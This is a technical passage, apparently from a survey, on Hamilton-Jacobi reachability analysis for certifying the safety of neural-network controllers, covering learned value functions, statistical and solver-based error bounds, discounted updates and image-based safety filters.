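| Could any policy be safe? | min over u of ∇V·f(x, u) | −0.2 |
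| Is this policy safe under the worst disturbance? | max over d of ∇V·f(x, π(x), d) | 0.95 |
| Could any policy be safe under the worst disturbance? | min over u, max over d, of ∇V·f(x, u, d) | −0.075 |

From this start, a safe policy exists for disturbances up to about 0.29.

### A neural network inside the Hamiltonian

A fixed neural-network policy π simplifies the Hamilton-Jacobi equation in principle by removing the minimum over actions. The equation becomes harder again when the network receives an imperfect measurement x + e instead of the true state x. The Hamiltonian then contains a maximum over e of ∇V·f(x, π(x + e), d), and finding the worst error requires optimising over the network's input.

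*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) uses a network verifier to bound the commands that the network can issue at each state for any permitted error, then lets an adversary choose any command within those bounds. The resulting value function V is at least as large as the true one, so V ≤ 0 still implies safety.

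Loose bounds on the network's output have the same effect as an extra disturbance. A policy that brakes at 0.8 is safe in the example above, with a value of −0.075. If the verifier can only establish that the command lies between 0.7 and 0.9, the computed value is 0.014 and the verifier raises a false alarm. With no information about the network, the adversary may choose any action. *A Novel Unified Framework for Solving Reachability, Viability and Invariance Problems* (Liao, Liang and colleagues, 2021) defines the set of states from which the system stays safe whatever the action. Any network is safe in this set, but the set is usually small.

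Lin and colleagues tested their method on a simulated rover that drives at 1 m/s among obstacles with its headlights off, so its position error can grow by 0.1 m per second along each axis. A network had learned to imitate a slower planning controller. Bounding the network on a grid over position, heading and time, with 100 points along each axis, took about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. Solving the equation then took about 20 seconds. The network's unsafe set was consistently larger than the planner's, partly because the network imitated the planner imperfectly and partly because the bounds were loose. For the planner, they also simulated 10,000 random error sequences from every grid point, but these simulations missed many unsafe states that they found by solving the equation.

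In a simpler task with one obstacle, they compared their method with NNV 2.0, a tool that propagates sets of states. NNV's unsafe sets were 1.9 to 3.2 times as large as the grid method's, and the ratio grew with the horizon. NNV took about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores, while the grid method took 27 seconds on a graphics processor. The times are hard to compare because the hardware differed, and other NNV settings might give tighter sets. The problem also had only three state variables, which favours a grid.

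### Kinks and viscosity solutions

The braking example is unusually well behaved. A value function often has kinks, where its slope jumps and ∇V does not exist. The fixed-speed car from the left-right example has one. At 20 m from the obstacle it can still move 2 m sideways, so from position y it can pass at a distance of |y| + 2 from the centre. With the obstacle's half-width of 1.5 m, the best value is

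V = 1.5 − (|y| + 2) = −0.5 − |y|.

The graph of V has a ridge at y = 0. The best action is full left to the left of the ridge and full right to the right of it, so the best policy jumps at the ridge. Other safe policies may not have to jump there, because V measures the widest achievable margin, and a policy may be safe with a smaller one.

It would be tempting to require the equation only where V is smooth, but this lets in false solutions. Suppose a point drifts along a line with ẋ = d and |d| ≤ 1, and the forbidden region is the interval of radius 1 around the origin, so h(x) = 1 − |x|. In the remaining s seconds, the disturbance can bring the point closer to the centre by s, or all the way if it is near enough. The true value is

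V = min{1, 1 − |x| + s}.

Without the cap at 1, the formula 1 − |x| + s still satisfies the final condition, and it satisfies the equation everywhere except at x = 0. But at the origin with s = 0.5 it gives 1.5, which is too large because h never exceeds 1.

The theory of viscosity solutions excludes such formulas with a test at each kink. Take a smooth function W that touches V from above at the kink, and use W's slopes in the equation in place of V's. The left-hand side must then be at least zero. If W touches V from below, the left-hand side must be at most zero. The false formula has a ridge at x = 0, and a W with a level top touches it from above with W_t = −1 and W_x = 0. For s = 0.5 the left-hand side is

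max{h − V, W_t + |W_x|} = max{−0.5, −1} = −0.5,

so the formula fails. Roughly speaking, V can have a ridge above h where the control chooses between two routes, but not where only the disturbance chooses.

Margellos and Lygeros prove that the value function is the only function with its final condition that passes this test everywhere. The name "viscosity solution" comes from a way of constructing the solution by adding a small term to the equation that smooths V, much as viscosity smooths the flow of a fluid, and then letting that term shrink to zero.

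Wang and colleagues note that with no time limit, V may be discontinuous even if f and h are smooth. For example, under ẋ = x, a point at the origin stays there forever, while a point slightly to its right eventually leaves any bounded allowed region, so the value jumps at the origin. For any finite horizon T, the value in this example is continuous, though it gets steeper as T grows.

### Unsafe at T or unsafe by T

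If we leave h − V out of the equation, what remains is

V_t + min over u, max over d, of ∇V·f = 0,  with V(x, T) = h(x).

With only a terminal cost h, the solution of the Hamilton-Jacobi equation is the value of h at time T, so it misses any violation that ends earlier. Suppose a point starts at −0.5 and moves right at speed 1, and the forbidden region is |x| < 0.1, with h = 0.1 − |x|. The point crosses the forbidden region around t = 0.5, when h reaches 0.1. At T = 1 it is at 0.5 and h = −0.4, a value that indicates safety.

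Comparing V with h at every moment corrects this. Mitchell and colleagues use another method, which gives the adversary a brake. It may slow the system down or freeze it at any moment, so once a trajectory enters the violation region, the adversary can hold it there until T. Freezing makes the rate of change zero, and the equation becomes

V_t + max{0, min over u, max over d, of ∇V·f} = 0.

The braking formula satisfies this equation too. For example, when the car is driving away from the wall, the minimum is v. Since v is negative, the maximum of v and zero is zero, so V stays equal to p.

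Freezing works when the constraint and the dynamics do not change over time. If the obstacle moves, it can move away from a frozen vehicle, so the value at T could again fail to reflect the collision. Comparing V with h(x, t) at each moment avoids this problem.

The distinction between "at T" and "by T" also matters for goals. Let the goal set be the states with ℓ(x) ≤ 0. Margellos and Lygeros show that solving the safety equation with the final condition V(x, T) = max{ℓ(x), h(x)} gives the states from which the system can avoid every violation and be in the goal set at time T. These are the two requirements in Zou and colleagues' lemma. Solving the equation tests them for each starting state separately, so V ≤ 0 can hold for all starting states even when no single continuous policy works for all of them. If the system is allowed to reach the goal at any time up to T, Margellos and Lygeros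 give the freezing input to the control, which can then stop the system on arrival.

### Moving constraints without a time axis

Fisac and colleagues handle goals, constraints and dynamics that all change with time. Let ℓ(x, t) ≤ 0 describe the goal and h(x, t) ≤ 0 the constraint. The system succeeds if it reaches the goal at some time up to T without an earlier violation, and the value function satisfies

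max{min{V_t + min over u, max over d, of ∇V·f, ℓ − V}, h − V} = 0,

with V(x, T) = max{ℓ(x, T), h(x, T)}. Mathematicians call this a double-obstacle inequality, where an "obstacle" is a function that V may not cross. Here h bounds V from below, because an earlier violation cannot be undone. The goal function ℓ bounds V from above wherever the constraint permits, because a system that has reached the goal has already succeeded. Without a goal, the inner minimum disappears, and the result is the earlier safety equation with h(x, t) in place of h(x).

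The numerical method starts from V at time T and repeats three operations for each earlier time on its list:

1. Move V back by one time step, using the Hamiltonian.
2. Replace V by ℓ at that time wherever ℓ is smaller.
3. Replace V by h at that time wherever h is larger.

The backward sweep already goes through every time step, so it only has to look up ℓ and h for the current one. The values of V at each step depend only on those one step later, so the computer needs to keep only one time slice of V in memory and can overwrite it at each step.

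A solver that treats time as a state variable does much more computation. It also sweeps backward, so it tracks both the clock time t on the grid and the length σ of the sweep so far. It computes a value for every combination of t and σ, but only those with t + σ = T are relevant to the original problem.

Fisac and colleagues first test their method on the falling square obstacle mentioned earlier, which moves at speed 1, while the vehicle has a maximum speed of 0.5. The vehicle's goal is a larger square that starts above the obstacle and moves down at speed 1.5. The time horizon is 0.5.

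Simple geometry gives the shape of the obstacle's triangular shadow, where a collision is unavoidable. A vehicle on the centre line must move 0.1 sideways, half the obstacle's width, before the lower edge arrives. Moving straight sideways takes 0.2 time units, so the vehicle must start at least 0.2 below the edge. Moving at 30° below the horizontal takes 0.23 time units but reduces the closing speed to 0.75, so starting 0.173 below the edge is enough. The shadow is therefore 0.173 deep on the centre line, and its depth shrinks to zero at the obstacle's corners.

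The slices of V change as the obstacle's centre falls from the origin. The point 0.25 below the origin lies in the shadow at t = 0 and inside the obstacle from t = 0.15 to t = 0.35. After that, the obstacle has passed and the point is free.

This example has an exact solution, so Fisac and colleagues could measure the numerical error. They compared about 20,000 points on the exact boundary with the computed boundary, using grids of 51 to 301 points per dimension. The average error was about a tenth of the grid spacing, and the largest was about half the spacing. Mitchell and colleagues found similar accuracy in a three-dimensional collision game between two vehicles, with an average error below 3 per cent of a grid cell and a largest error of about one cell.

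These errors are small, but Mitchell and colleagues point out that they can have either sign. The computed unsafe set can therefore be slightly too small, and a starting state with a computed value just below zero may be unsafe. A proof that a starting state is safe requires a computed value below zero by more than a guaranteed bound on the error. Good results on a few solved examples do not establish such a bound. Lin and colleagues' guarantees have the same limitation, since their bounds cover the network but not the grid error.

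Fisac and colleagues' other example compares their method with adding time to the state. An attacker moves in the plane towards a moving target while a defender on a vertical line tries to intercept the attacker and an obstacle grows between them. The problem has three state variables. With time as a fourth, the computation took about 1 hour and 50 minutes on a laptop, using 45 points per dimension. Their method took about 3 minutes with 51 points per dimension, and the two boundaries agreed to well within a grid cell.

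The paper describes the difference as two orders of magnitude, but the reported times differ by a factor of about 37. The augmented grid had 4.1 million points and the other had 133,000, a ratio of 31, so the extra dimension explains most of the difference in time. If both grids had 51 points per dimension, the usual scaling suggests the factor would be about 70.

Adding time to the state therefore helps in definitions and proofs, but it wastes computation on a grid. A violation budget does need its own grid axis, because the solver has to compute values for different budgets at the same state and time.

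### What a grid costs

A grid with N points along each of n axes has Nⁿ points. The following figures assume 100 points per axis and 4 bytes per value.

| State variables | Grid points | Memory for one slice of V |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁴ | 40 kB |
| 3 | 10⁶ | 4 MB |
| 4 | 10⁸ | 400 MB |
| 5 | 10¹⁰ | 40 GB |
| 6 | 10¹² | 4 TB |

Computing time grows even faster with resolution. The usual schemes are stable only if information crosses at most about one grid cell per time step, so a finer grid also needs shorter steps. Liao and colleagues estimate the total work at about n·Nⁿ⁺¹ for n state variables and N grid points per dimension. Doubling the resolution therefore multiplies the time by 16 with three state variables and by 128 with six.

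Wang and colleagues put the practical limit on standard hardware at six state variables, and even that assumes a coarse grid. Six axes with 40 points each need 16 GB per slice. In their example, a car with five state variables on a race track, they used 122 and 82 points for the position and 72 for the heading, but only 13 for the speed and 17 for the turn rate. The grid still had 159 million points. A grid for a quadrotor with twelve state variables would need 4 TB with just 10 points per axis.

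In 2005, Mitchell and colleagues could study systems with up to three state variables interactively, and systems with four or five slowly. Hardware and software have since become much faster. In *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, Weekly and Bayen (2026) compute an unsafe set for a three-dimensional pursuit game in 9 milliseconds on one workstation graphics processor. A four-dimensional problem with 31 points per axis takes 16 milliseconds. A robot can therefore recompute the set as it moves, for instance when the wind changes, instead of relying on one prepared in advance. But the limit on dimensions has hardly moved, because at 100 points per axis, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only one and a half more dimensions.

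For fixed constraints and dynamics, Liao and colleagues save some memory by storing a different function, the longest time the system can delay a violation. In the braking example, this is v − √(v² + 2p) for a car that cannot stop in time and infinity for one that can. A single copy covers every horizon up to the longest computed, since the states unsafe for horizon T are those with a delay of at most T. But this function jumps to infinity at the edge of the unsafe set. Mitchell and colleagues prefer the continuous V because such jumps are hard to represent accurately on a grid, and because V also measures how much margin a safe state has.

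Reducing the number of state variables gives a larger saving. Two vehicles in the plane have six state variables, two coordinates and a heading for each. Mitchell and colleagues reduce these to three by describing one vehicle's position and heading relative to the other. They applied the resulting sets to about 1,600 cases from air traffic records in northern California and Nevada. The method detected every potential conflict and raised three false alarms.

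Bansal and colleagues review methods that split a system into smaller subsystems. For some systems, such as a quadrotor model with ten state variables, the results are exact even if the subsystems share variables. For linear systems, other methods compute V at a single state and time without a grid.

Many of these reductions rely on structure that a learned policy can destroy. A quadrotor near hover may move almost independently along its different axes, so each axis can be checked separately for whether a safe policy exists. But a network that takes all ten state variables as input can make the command for one axis depend on the position along another. The closed-loop system then can't be split by axis, even though the physical system can. Treating the influence of the other axes as a disturbance restores the split but enlarges the unsafe set. The alternative is to keep all the variables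 and train a neural network to approximate V instead of using a grid.

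## Learned value functions and how their errors are checked

A neural network can replace the grid that limits Hamilton-Jacobi computations to about six state variables. It takes the state x and the time t as inputs and outputs V_θ(x, t), an estimate of the value function, where θ is the network's weights. For nine state variables, a grid with 100 points on each axis has 10¹⁸ points, whereas a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons stores about 11,300 numbers. But a network has no grid spacing that engineers can refine until the error is small enough, so they have to check its output in other ways.

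### Training on the equation itself

DeepReach, which Somil Bansal and Claire Tomlin introduced in 2021, established the approach. It needs no examples of correct values, only the dynamics and the constraint function. For a network V_θ, let

D = ∂V_θ/∂t + min over u, max over d, of ∇V_θ·f(x, u, d).

The true value function makes max{h − V, D} equal to zero everywhere. Training picks random pairs (x, t), computes the residual max{h − V_θ, D} at each, and adjusts the weights to reduce its average size. The residual depends on the network's slopes as well as its output, so DeepReach uses sine activations, which represent slopes well.

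The network must also satisfy V_θ(x, T) = h(x). The original DeepReach added a second penalty for errors at time T, which engineers had to balance against the first. A later version builds the condition into the formula

V_θ(x, t) = h(x) + (T − t)·N_θ(x, t),

where N_θ is the network's raw output. At t = T the second term vanishes, whatever the weights are.

The value at an earlier time depends on the values at later times, so a network trained on all times at once may fit its early values to later ones that are still wrong. In *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025) first train the network at t = T alone. They then extend the range of times slightly further back whenever the largest residual in a batch of samples falls below a threshold.

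The trained network also supplies a safety policy, which at each state and time takes the action that minimises ∇V_θ·f.

### A small loss with a wrong value

If a smooth network had zero residual at every state and time and met the terminal condition at T, it would equal the true value function. Training only makes the average residual small at the sampled points, so the network can still have a dangerous error.

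Suppose a car 2.4 m wide drives towards a gap 2 m wide, and can move sideways at up to 1 m/s. Let y be its distance from the centre line and s the time left before it reaches the gap. At the gap it overlaps the nearer wall by |y| + 0.2, which is at least 0.2 m even if the car is perfectly centred. The true value is therefore

V = max{0.2, |y| + 0.2 − s},

and every start is unsafe. The formula |y| + 0.2 − s, without the maximum, is a false solution like the one in the previous section. It has the correct value at the gap and fails the equation only at its kink on the centre line. Half a second before the gap it gives −0.3 at y = 0, which would mean 30 cm to spare.

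A random sample almost never lands exactly on the centre line. A smooth network can't reproduce the kink there, but it can round it off over about a millimetre, for instance by replacing |y| with √(y² + 0.001²). Its residual is then close to 1 in a strip a few millimetres wide and close to zero elsewhere, and averages about 0.0005 over a road 4 m wide. Yet the error in that strip leads the network to wrongly give a safe value, half a second before the gap, to every position within 30 cm of the centre.

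Wang and colleagues therefore state that learned certificates carry no guarantee by themselves. Simulation would expose this particular error immediately, because every run that starts in the 60 cm crashes.

### Testing the safe set by simulation

In *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, Lin and Bansal (2023) derive a statistical guarantee from simulation in four steps.

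1. Choose a margin δ ≥ 0 and let S be the set of starts with V_θ(x, 0) ≤ −δ.
2. Draw N starts independently at random from S.
3. Simulate the network's safety policy from each start up to time T, and count the k starts that lead to a violation.
4. Choose a small β and find the ε for which

Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i) = β,  summing over i from 0 to k.

With confidence 1 − β, at most a fraction ε of S is then unsafe. This means that the probability of drawing a sample for which this bound is false is at most β. To check a separately trained controller, engineers can simulate it in step 3 instead.

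The formula is easiest to follow when no simulation fails. If the unsafe share were larger than ε, each random start would be safe with probability below 1 − ε, and all N would be safe with probability below (1 − ε)^N. Setting this probability equal to β gives

ε = 1 − β^(1/N).

For N = 10,000 and β = 10⁻⁶, ln β is −13.8, so ε ≈ 13.8/10,000, or about 0.14 per cent. One violation among the 10,000 simulations raises ε to 0.17 per cent, while 100,000 simulations with no violations would lower it to 0.014 per cent. The formula does not depend on the number of state variables, so the method works for systems with too many variables for a grid.

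Lin and Bansal derive the result from scenario optimisation, which replaces a constraint that must hold for nearly all cases with one that must hold for sampled cases, except for a few that it discards. They also derive it from conformal prediction, which uses held-out samples to set error limits on any model's output. In the conformal version, the safe share of S follows a Beta distribution with parameters N − k and k + 1. The two derivations give the same limit, and Lin and Bansal prove that, in general, the usual form of conformal prediction reduces to a scenario problem. Statisticians call this the Clopper–Pearson limit and have long used it to bound a proportion estimated from a sample, as in a poll or a test of a batch of parts.

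The main test system has nine state variables. Three vehicles drive at a fixed speed of 0.6, turn at up to 1.1 radians per second, and must stay more than 0.25 apart. In one run, 731 of 3,684,118 simulations ended in a collision, so with 90 per cent confidence, at least 99.979 per cent of the set is safe.

An earlier version of the method allowed no failures. It had to increase δ until every failing sample was outside S, so a few outliers could make it discard a large part of the safe states. Accepting some failures increased the volume of the set from 0.56 to 0.81 and lowered the certified safe share from 99.999 to 99.974 per cent. This raises the limit on the unsafe share 26-fold, and whether the larger set justifies that depends on the application.

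Simulations can also improve the network. Lin and Bansal retrained it to predict the worst value reached under its own policy from each starting state, weighting cautious errors a thousandth as heavily as optimistic ones. They then required 99.99 per cent safety at β = 10⁻¹⁶, which takes about 370,000 simulations if none fails. Retraining raised the certified volume from 0.782 to 0.8 for the three vehicles, and from 0.334 to 0.366 for a rocket with six state variables that had to reach a landing zone. When the rocket also had to avoid no-go zones, no set from the original network met the standard, but the retrained network gave one with a volume of 0.19.

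### Shares of starts and individual starts

The guarantee limits the share of starts that lead to a violation under one sampling distribution. If one start in 10,000 leads to a violation, there is a 37 per cent chance that 10,000 random simulations include none of them, by the same calculation as for the 5 mm strip of road earlier. A clean test is therefore weak evidence against a failure set of that size, which the limit of 0.14 per cent allows for. A proof over all states would rule out even a single failing start.

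This matters most where failures concentrate in thin sets, as they do when a continuous policy must choose between left and right. The 5 mm strip makes up 0.1 per cent of uniformly sampled positions, which is below the limit. But if normal lane-keeping holds the car within 5 cm of the centre line, and the strip lies within that range, about 5 per cent of real starts are in it. The calculation is still correct, but only for a car placed uniformly at random across the road.

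Lin and Bansal consider systems without disturbances and leave worst-case disturbances to future work. Drawing disturbances at random would extend the guarantee only to random disturbances. In the rover experiment described earlier, tests with random errors missed many of the unsafe states.

### Error bounds for every state and time

The equation can also bound the network's error at all states, provided that the bound uses the largest residual instead of the average. Suppose V_θ ≥ h everywhere and D ≤ δ everywhere. Starting from (x, t), let the system follow the network's safety policy. Whatever the disturbance does, V_θ then rises by at most δ per second. At the worst moment τ on the trajectory,

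h(x(τ)) ≤ V_θ(x(τ), τ) ≤ V_θ(x, t) + δ(τ − t).

Hence V(x, t) ≤ V_θ(x, t) + δ(T − t), and every initial state x with V_θ(x, 0) ≤ −δT is safe. In the example with the gap, the largest residual is 1. Half a second before the gap, the bound adds 0.5 to the network's value of −0.3 and gives 0.2, which is the true value.

The hard part is to find the largest residual over infinitely many pairs. Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues use an SMT solver, a program that either finds numbers satisfying a set of formulas or proves that none exist. They ask it for a state where the condition at T is wrong by more than ε₁, or a pair where the residual exceeds ε₂ in size. If neither exists, then

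|V_θ(x, t) − V(x, t)| ≤ ε₁ + ε₂(T − t)

throughout the region. Their solver, dReal, works to a numerical tolerance, so it may return a counterexample that is not a real one, but its proofs that no counterexample exists are exact. When it finds a counterexample, training resumes with a tenth of the samples placed nearby.

The published test uses a point mass with two state variables, position and velocity, over one second. The network has one hidden layer of 16 neurons. Solanki and colleagues tightened the bound by 10 per cent after each success.

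| Error bound sought | Extra training | Verification time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.300 | 837 s | 1,367 s | Proved |
| 0.270 | None | 22 s | Counterexample |
| 0.270 | 181 s | 2,735 s | Proved |
| 0.243 | None | 5,537 s | Proved |
| 0.219 | None | 237 s | Counterexample |

Further training could not reach 0.219, so the final bound is 0.243. This bound is loose, since allowing for an error of that size moves the edge of the test's set, the disc ‖x‖² ≤ 0.5, from a radius of 0.71 to 0.86. Verification took 2¾ hours for a system that a grid handles easily. Larger networks make the formulas longer, and Solanki and colleagues acknowledge that dReal limits the network's size in practice. This proof is very far from the scale at which learned value functions are attractive, which is nine or more state variables.

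Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *ConDR*, work at that scale with a weaker guarantee. They observe that the sign of the residual matters. Where D is positive, the network may label unsafe states as safe, while a negative D only makes it more cautious. DeepReach penalises both equally. Their method instead trains for D ≤ −ε, with a chosen margin ε, so that small training errors still leave D below zero. They also use the formula

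V_θ(x, t) = h(x) + (T − t)·log(1 + e^(N_θ(x, t))),

in which the logarithm is always positive. The network therefore satisfies V_θ ≥ h for any weights. Labelling every state unsafe would satisfy both conditions, so a further term in the loss draws either D towards −ε or V_θ towards h at each point.

If training solved this shifted problem exactly, the result would lie between V and V + ε(T − t). It would classify every unsafe state as unsafe, and with ε = 0.1 and one second left it would exceed V by at most 0.1. A margin also covers some error in the dynamics model. If V_θ changes by at most 0.5 for each metre per second of speed, an unmodelled acceleration of 0.2 m/s² changes D by at most 0.1, so a network with D ≤ −0.1 everywhere would remain conservative.

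A real network only approximates the solution, and Givens and colleagues note that finitely many samples can only give a probabilistic estimate of the largest residual. They compared their method with DeepReach and with MADR, a variant that also learns from simulated trajectories. The systems ranged from a two-aircraft system with three state variables to a quadrotor with 13, each with a horizon of 1. In every setting, their networks mislabelled the fewest unsafe states and had the fewest collisions, while intervening only slightly more often. These test results are good evidence for one-sided training, but they do not amount to a proof.

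*Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (2026) applies the same principle to scenes with many round obstacles. Its network takes as input only the obstacles within a window around the robot. When two obstacles have to be merged, the method replaces them with a single disc that covers both, which can make the estimate more conservative but never less.

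Other researchers seek complete proofs by leaving out either time or the network. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) builds on a method that trains a value network on the state alone. That method searches for violations of the required conditions, retrains on them, and periodically attempts a proof by mixed-integer programming, a form of exact optimisation. The paper argues that scattered counterexamples give the network only local feedback, and it proposes a more systematic search. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) uses no network. It divides the state space into cells, computes upper and lower bounds on the value, and subdivides only the cells that the bounds leave undecided.

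Engineers can also check individual actions while the system runs. Wang and colleagues describe a filter that predicts the system's trajectory if it takes a proposed action and then follows the learned safety policy. The filter surrounds this trajectory with a tube that allows for bounded disturbances, and approves the action only if the tube avoids the violation region. The learned value function can then be wrong without endangering the system, because the filter uses the tube to decide whether to approve each action.

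### Wind that varies from place to place

A value function that depends on time can solve a problem in which an unknown varies in space, such as the strength of the wind around a drone flying between buildings. Nobody can train a network for every possible wind pattern. It is safe to assume the strongest possible wind everywhere, but that assumption may keep the drone from flying at all.

Tonkens, Yip and colleagues (2025), in *From Space to Time*, use the fact that a moving drone experiences spatial changes as changes over time. If the wind changes by at most L per metre and the drone flies at no more than M metres per second, the wind it meets changes by at most L·M per second. Before the flight, they compute value functions for disturbances whose bound grows steadily to a maximum, with the rate of growth as one of the inputs. The drone must be able to reach a fallback region, such as the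 open air above the buildings, before the bound reaches that maximum.

During the flight, the drone estimates the current wind and how fast it is changing, and computes

time left = (maximum wind − current wind) / rate of change.

If the maximum wind speed is 2 m/s and the current wind is 0.8 m/s and rising by 0.3 m/s each second, the time left is 4 s, so the filter evaluates the value function with 4 s to go. Time here measures how long the wind could take to reach its maximum, instead of how long the drone has been flying.

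Tonkens and colleagues simulated a drone that had four state variables and ten goals to visit. They ran 50 flights with random wind fields for each method. They computed value functions both on a grid and with DeepReach.

| Value function | Assumption about the wind | Flights with a violation | Mean closest distance to goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Stays at its current level | 96% | 1.09 |
| Grid | Always at its maximum | 0% | 1.95 |
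| Grid | Grows at the estimated rate | 2% | 0.78 |
| DeepReach | Stays at its current level | 90% | 1.19 |
| DeepReach | Grows at the estimated rate | 34% | 1.02 |

With the value function computed on a grid, the new method was almost as safe as the worst-case assumption and came much closer to the goals. With DeepReach, a third of the flights failed under the same assumption about the wind. The paper attributes this mainly to inaccuracy in the learned value function, since many of the violations happened outside the windy areas. The problem had only four state variables, which is reason to be cautious about relying on unchecked networks for larger problems.

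The team also flew small real drones, using a model with six state variables and simulating wind by altering the measured positions. The drones crashed in four of five flights when the wind was assumed to be constant, and in none of five with the new method. By the formula above, five flights without a crash show with 95 per cent confidence only that the new method's crash rate is below 45 per cent.

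A drawback of reducing a wind in several directions to one clock is that the filter has to combine the worst wind estimate with the worst rate of change. The method also needs an accurate model of the drone and reasonable estimates of the wind.

### The discounted safety update

Reinforcement learning can estimate a value function without a formula for the dynamics. It needs only observed transitions from a state x under an action u to a next state x′. The natural starting point is the discrete-time recursion with the time index removed:

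V(x) = max{h(x), min over u of V(x′)}.

Without a horizon to start from, this recursion can have many solutions. For example, any constant larger than every value of h satisfies it, so a learner that begins with such a constant never improves.

Ganai and colleagues describe the usual remedy, which introduces a discount factor γ slightly below 1:

V(x) = (1 − γ)h(x) + γ max{h(x), min over u of V(x′)}.

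Each update now shrinks the difference between any two candidate functions to at most γ times its previous size, so repeated updates converge to a single solution. Their survey lists applications with up to 112 state variables, many of them lidar readings.

The discount also changes the answer. Suppose a car has no choice of action and stays 1 m clear of an obstacle for n steps, so that h = −1. It then hits the obstacle and remains there with h = 0.5. Working backward from the collision gives

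V = −1 + 1.5γⁿ.

The value is positive only if γⁿ exceeds 2/3. With γ = 0.99, it is positive for a collision 40 steps ahead but negative for one 41 steps ahead, so the state then counts as safe. If a step lasts 0.05 s, the method misses collisions more than about 2 s away. With γ = 0.999, the limit is about 20 s.

Such a limit depends on the car's margin before the collision, so it does not act like a fixed horizon T. With γ = 0.99, reducing that margin from 1 m to 10 cm changes the value to −0.1 + 0.6γⁿ and raises the limit from 2 s to almost 9 s. An engineer who needs safety for exactly 5 s therefore can't get it by choosing γ.

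### Discounting with the clock restored

In *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues (2026) keep the time variable and change what the value function measures. They warn that the usual discounting can make the computed safe set too large or too small. Letting the discount vanish removes this error, but also the guarantee that the updates converge.

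Their running cost is zero outside a target region and nonzero inside it. Applied to avoidance, with the signs used here, the cost c is positive in the violation region, and the value is the smallest possible total

V_λ(x, t) = min over u of ∫ e^(−λ(τ − t)) c(x(τ)) dτ,  for τ from t to T.

The discount weight is always positive, so it can shrink the cost of a late violation but never reduce it to zero. For any discount rate λ, a positive value means the system cannot avoid entering the violation region before T. Solanki and colleagues prove the corresponding result for reaching a target and note that avoidance is analogous.

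They then consider an update that a reinforcement-learning algorithm could perform, using a time step σ, an approximate simulation of the dynamics and an approximate cost for each step. For λ > 0 this update has a unique solution. As σ shrinks to zero, the solution converges uniformly on every bounded region to V_λ, the viscosity solution of the time-dependent discounted equation. The proof relies on a general theorem by Barles and Souganidis, which requires that a larger input function never produce a smaller output, that the results stay bounded, and that a single small step agree with the differential equation. The theorem concerns the exact solution of each update, so it does not cover the error of a neural network that approximates that solution.

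The experiment with a learned network tests only part of what the theorem covers. The network's only inputs are the position and velocity of a point mass, and the experiment compares it with a grid solution of the stationary equation, which has no time variable. With λ = 1 per second and a step of 0.05 s, the mean error on a grid of 201 by 201 points was about 0.02 and the largest was about 0.10. No experiment trains a network on the time-dependent problem.

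This value function also has a practical weakness. With λ = 1, a cost of 1 that occurs 5 s from now contributes e⁻⁵ ≈ 0.007, a third of the mean error. The exact value would have the correct sign, but the network's output might not. The value is also exactly zero at every safe start, so it doesn't measure how much margin the system has. Solanki and colleagues had this problem even on a grid, where they could not extract the boundary of the set directly from the computed values.

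### Safety filters that learn from images

Recent safety filters apply the discounted update to problems for which nobody can write down h or f. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) apply it to a robot arm that must pick up an open bag of sweets without spilling them. They train a world model, a network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers called the latent state and predicts how actions will change it. A classifier learns from labelled images which latent states show a failure, and its output serves as h. They then run the discounted update on trajectories that the world model generates, so the robot needs no further dangerous trials.

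In tests, the safety monitor reached an F1 score of 0.984, where 1 means no missed failures and no false alarms. Adding the filter to a policy trained by imitation reduced safety failures by 63.6 per cent. On the real arm, the filter corrected a human operator who was about to spill the sweets.

Later filters cover more situations with a single network. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) describes a filter that takes the constraint as a sentence, such as an instruction not to touch a particular object. It reduced violations and partly generalized to constraints it had not seen in training. *CrossSafe* (2026), by the same three researchers, describes a shared filter trained on four two-armed robots. It reduced collisions on a fifth without further training.

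All three filters omit time. Their value functions represent whether the system can avoid failure forever, and discounting changes this to a vaguer measure of safety in the near future. For a fixed constraint, omitting time does little harm to the safety policy itself, since the system can avoid a fixed violation region without tracking time. But these filters can't establish safety up to a chosen T. If a robot's task lasts 10 s and a container under a running tap will inevitably overflow after 60 s, an undiscounted filter would treat failure as already unavoidable, while a discounted one might or might not.

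Moving constraints are also harder to handle without time as an input to the network. A network with that input can learn a known schedule, such as a gate that closes at a fixed moment. Otherwise, the images or the latent state must contain enough information to predict when the gate will close.

The error bounds from the equation also cannot be used, because they require formulas for the dynamics and the constraint. Nakamura and colleagues state that even a perfect solution would provide assurance only with respect to the data used to train the world model and the classifier. In their driving test, they limited the generated trajectories to 25 steps, or 1.25 s, to keep the world model from drifting too far from the situations in its training data. Tabbara and colleagues cite several recent methods that use conformal prediction to bound the errors of learned filters. Those bounds depend on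 the sampled situations, so they may not hold in a new kitchen or with an unfamiliar object.

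## Enclosing the reachable tuple of a neural-network controller

Forward enclosure starts from X_init and builds an over-approximation of the reachable tuple R slice by slice, without needing a value function. It compares each slice with the states forbidden at that time.

### One step of the enclosure

Let X̂_k be the enclosing set at step k and A(k) the set of states forbidden at that step. The verifier begins with a set X̂_0 that contains X_init and avoids A(0). It then repeats four operations:

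1. Bound the network, by finding a set U_k that contains π(x) for every x in X̂_k.
2. Bound the dynamics, by finding a set that contains f(x, u) for every x in X̂_k and u in U_k.
3. Combine the two into a set X̂_{k+1} that contains x + δ(f(x, u) + ε) for all these x and u and every permitted disturbance ε.
4. Check that X̂_{k+1} avoids A(k+1).

If the true state at step k lies in X̂_k, its command lies in U_k, so the next state lies in X̂_{k+1}. By induction, the sets contain every trajectory, and the loop is safe if the check succeeds at every step up to N. If a check fails, the answer is "unknown".

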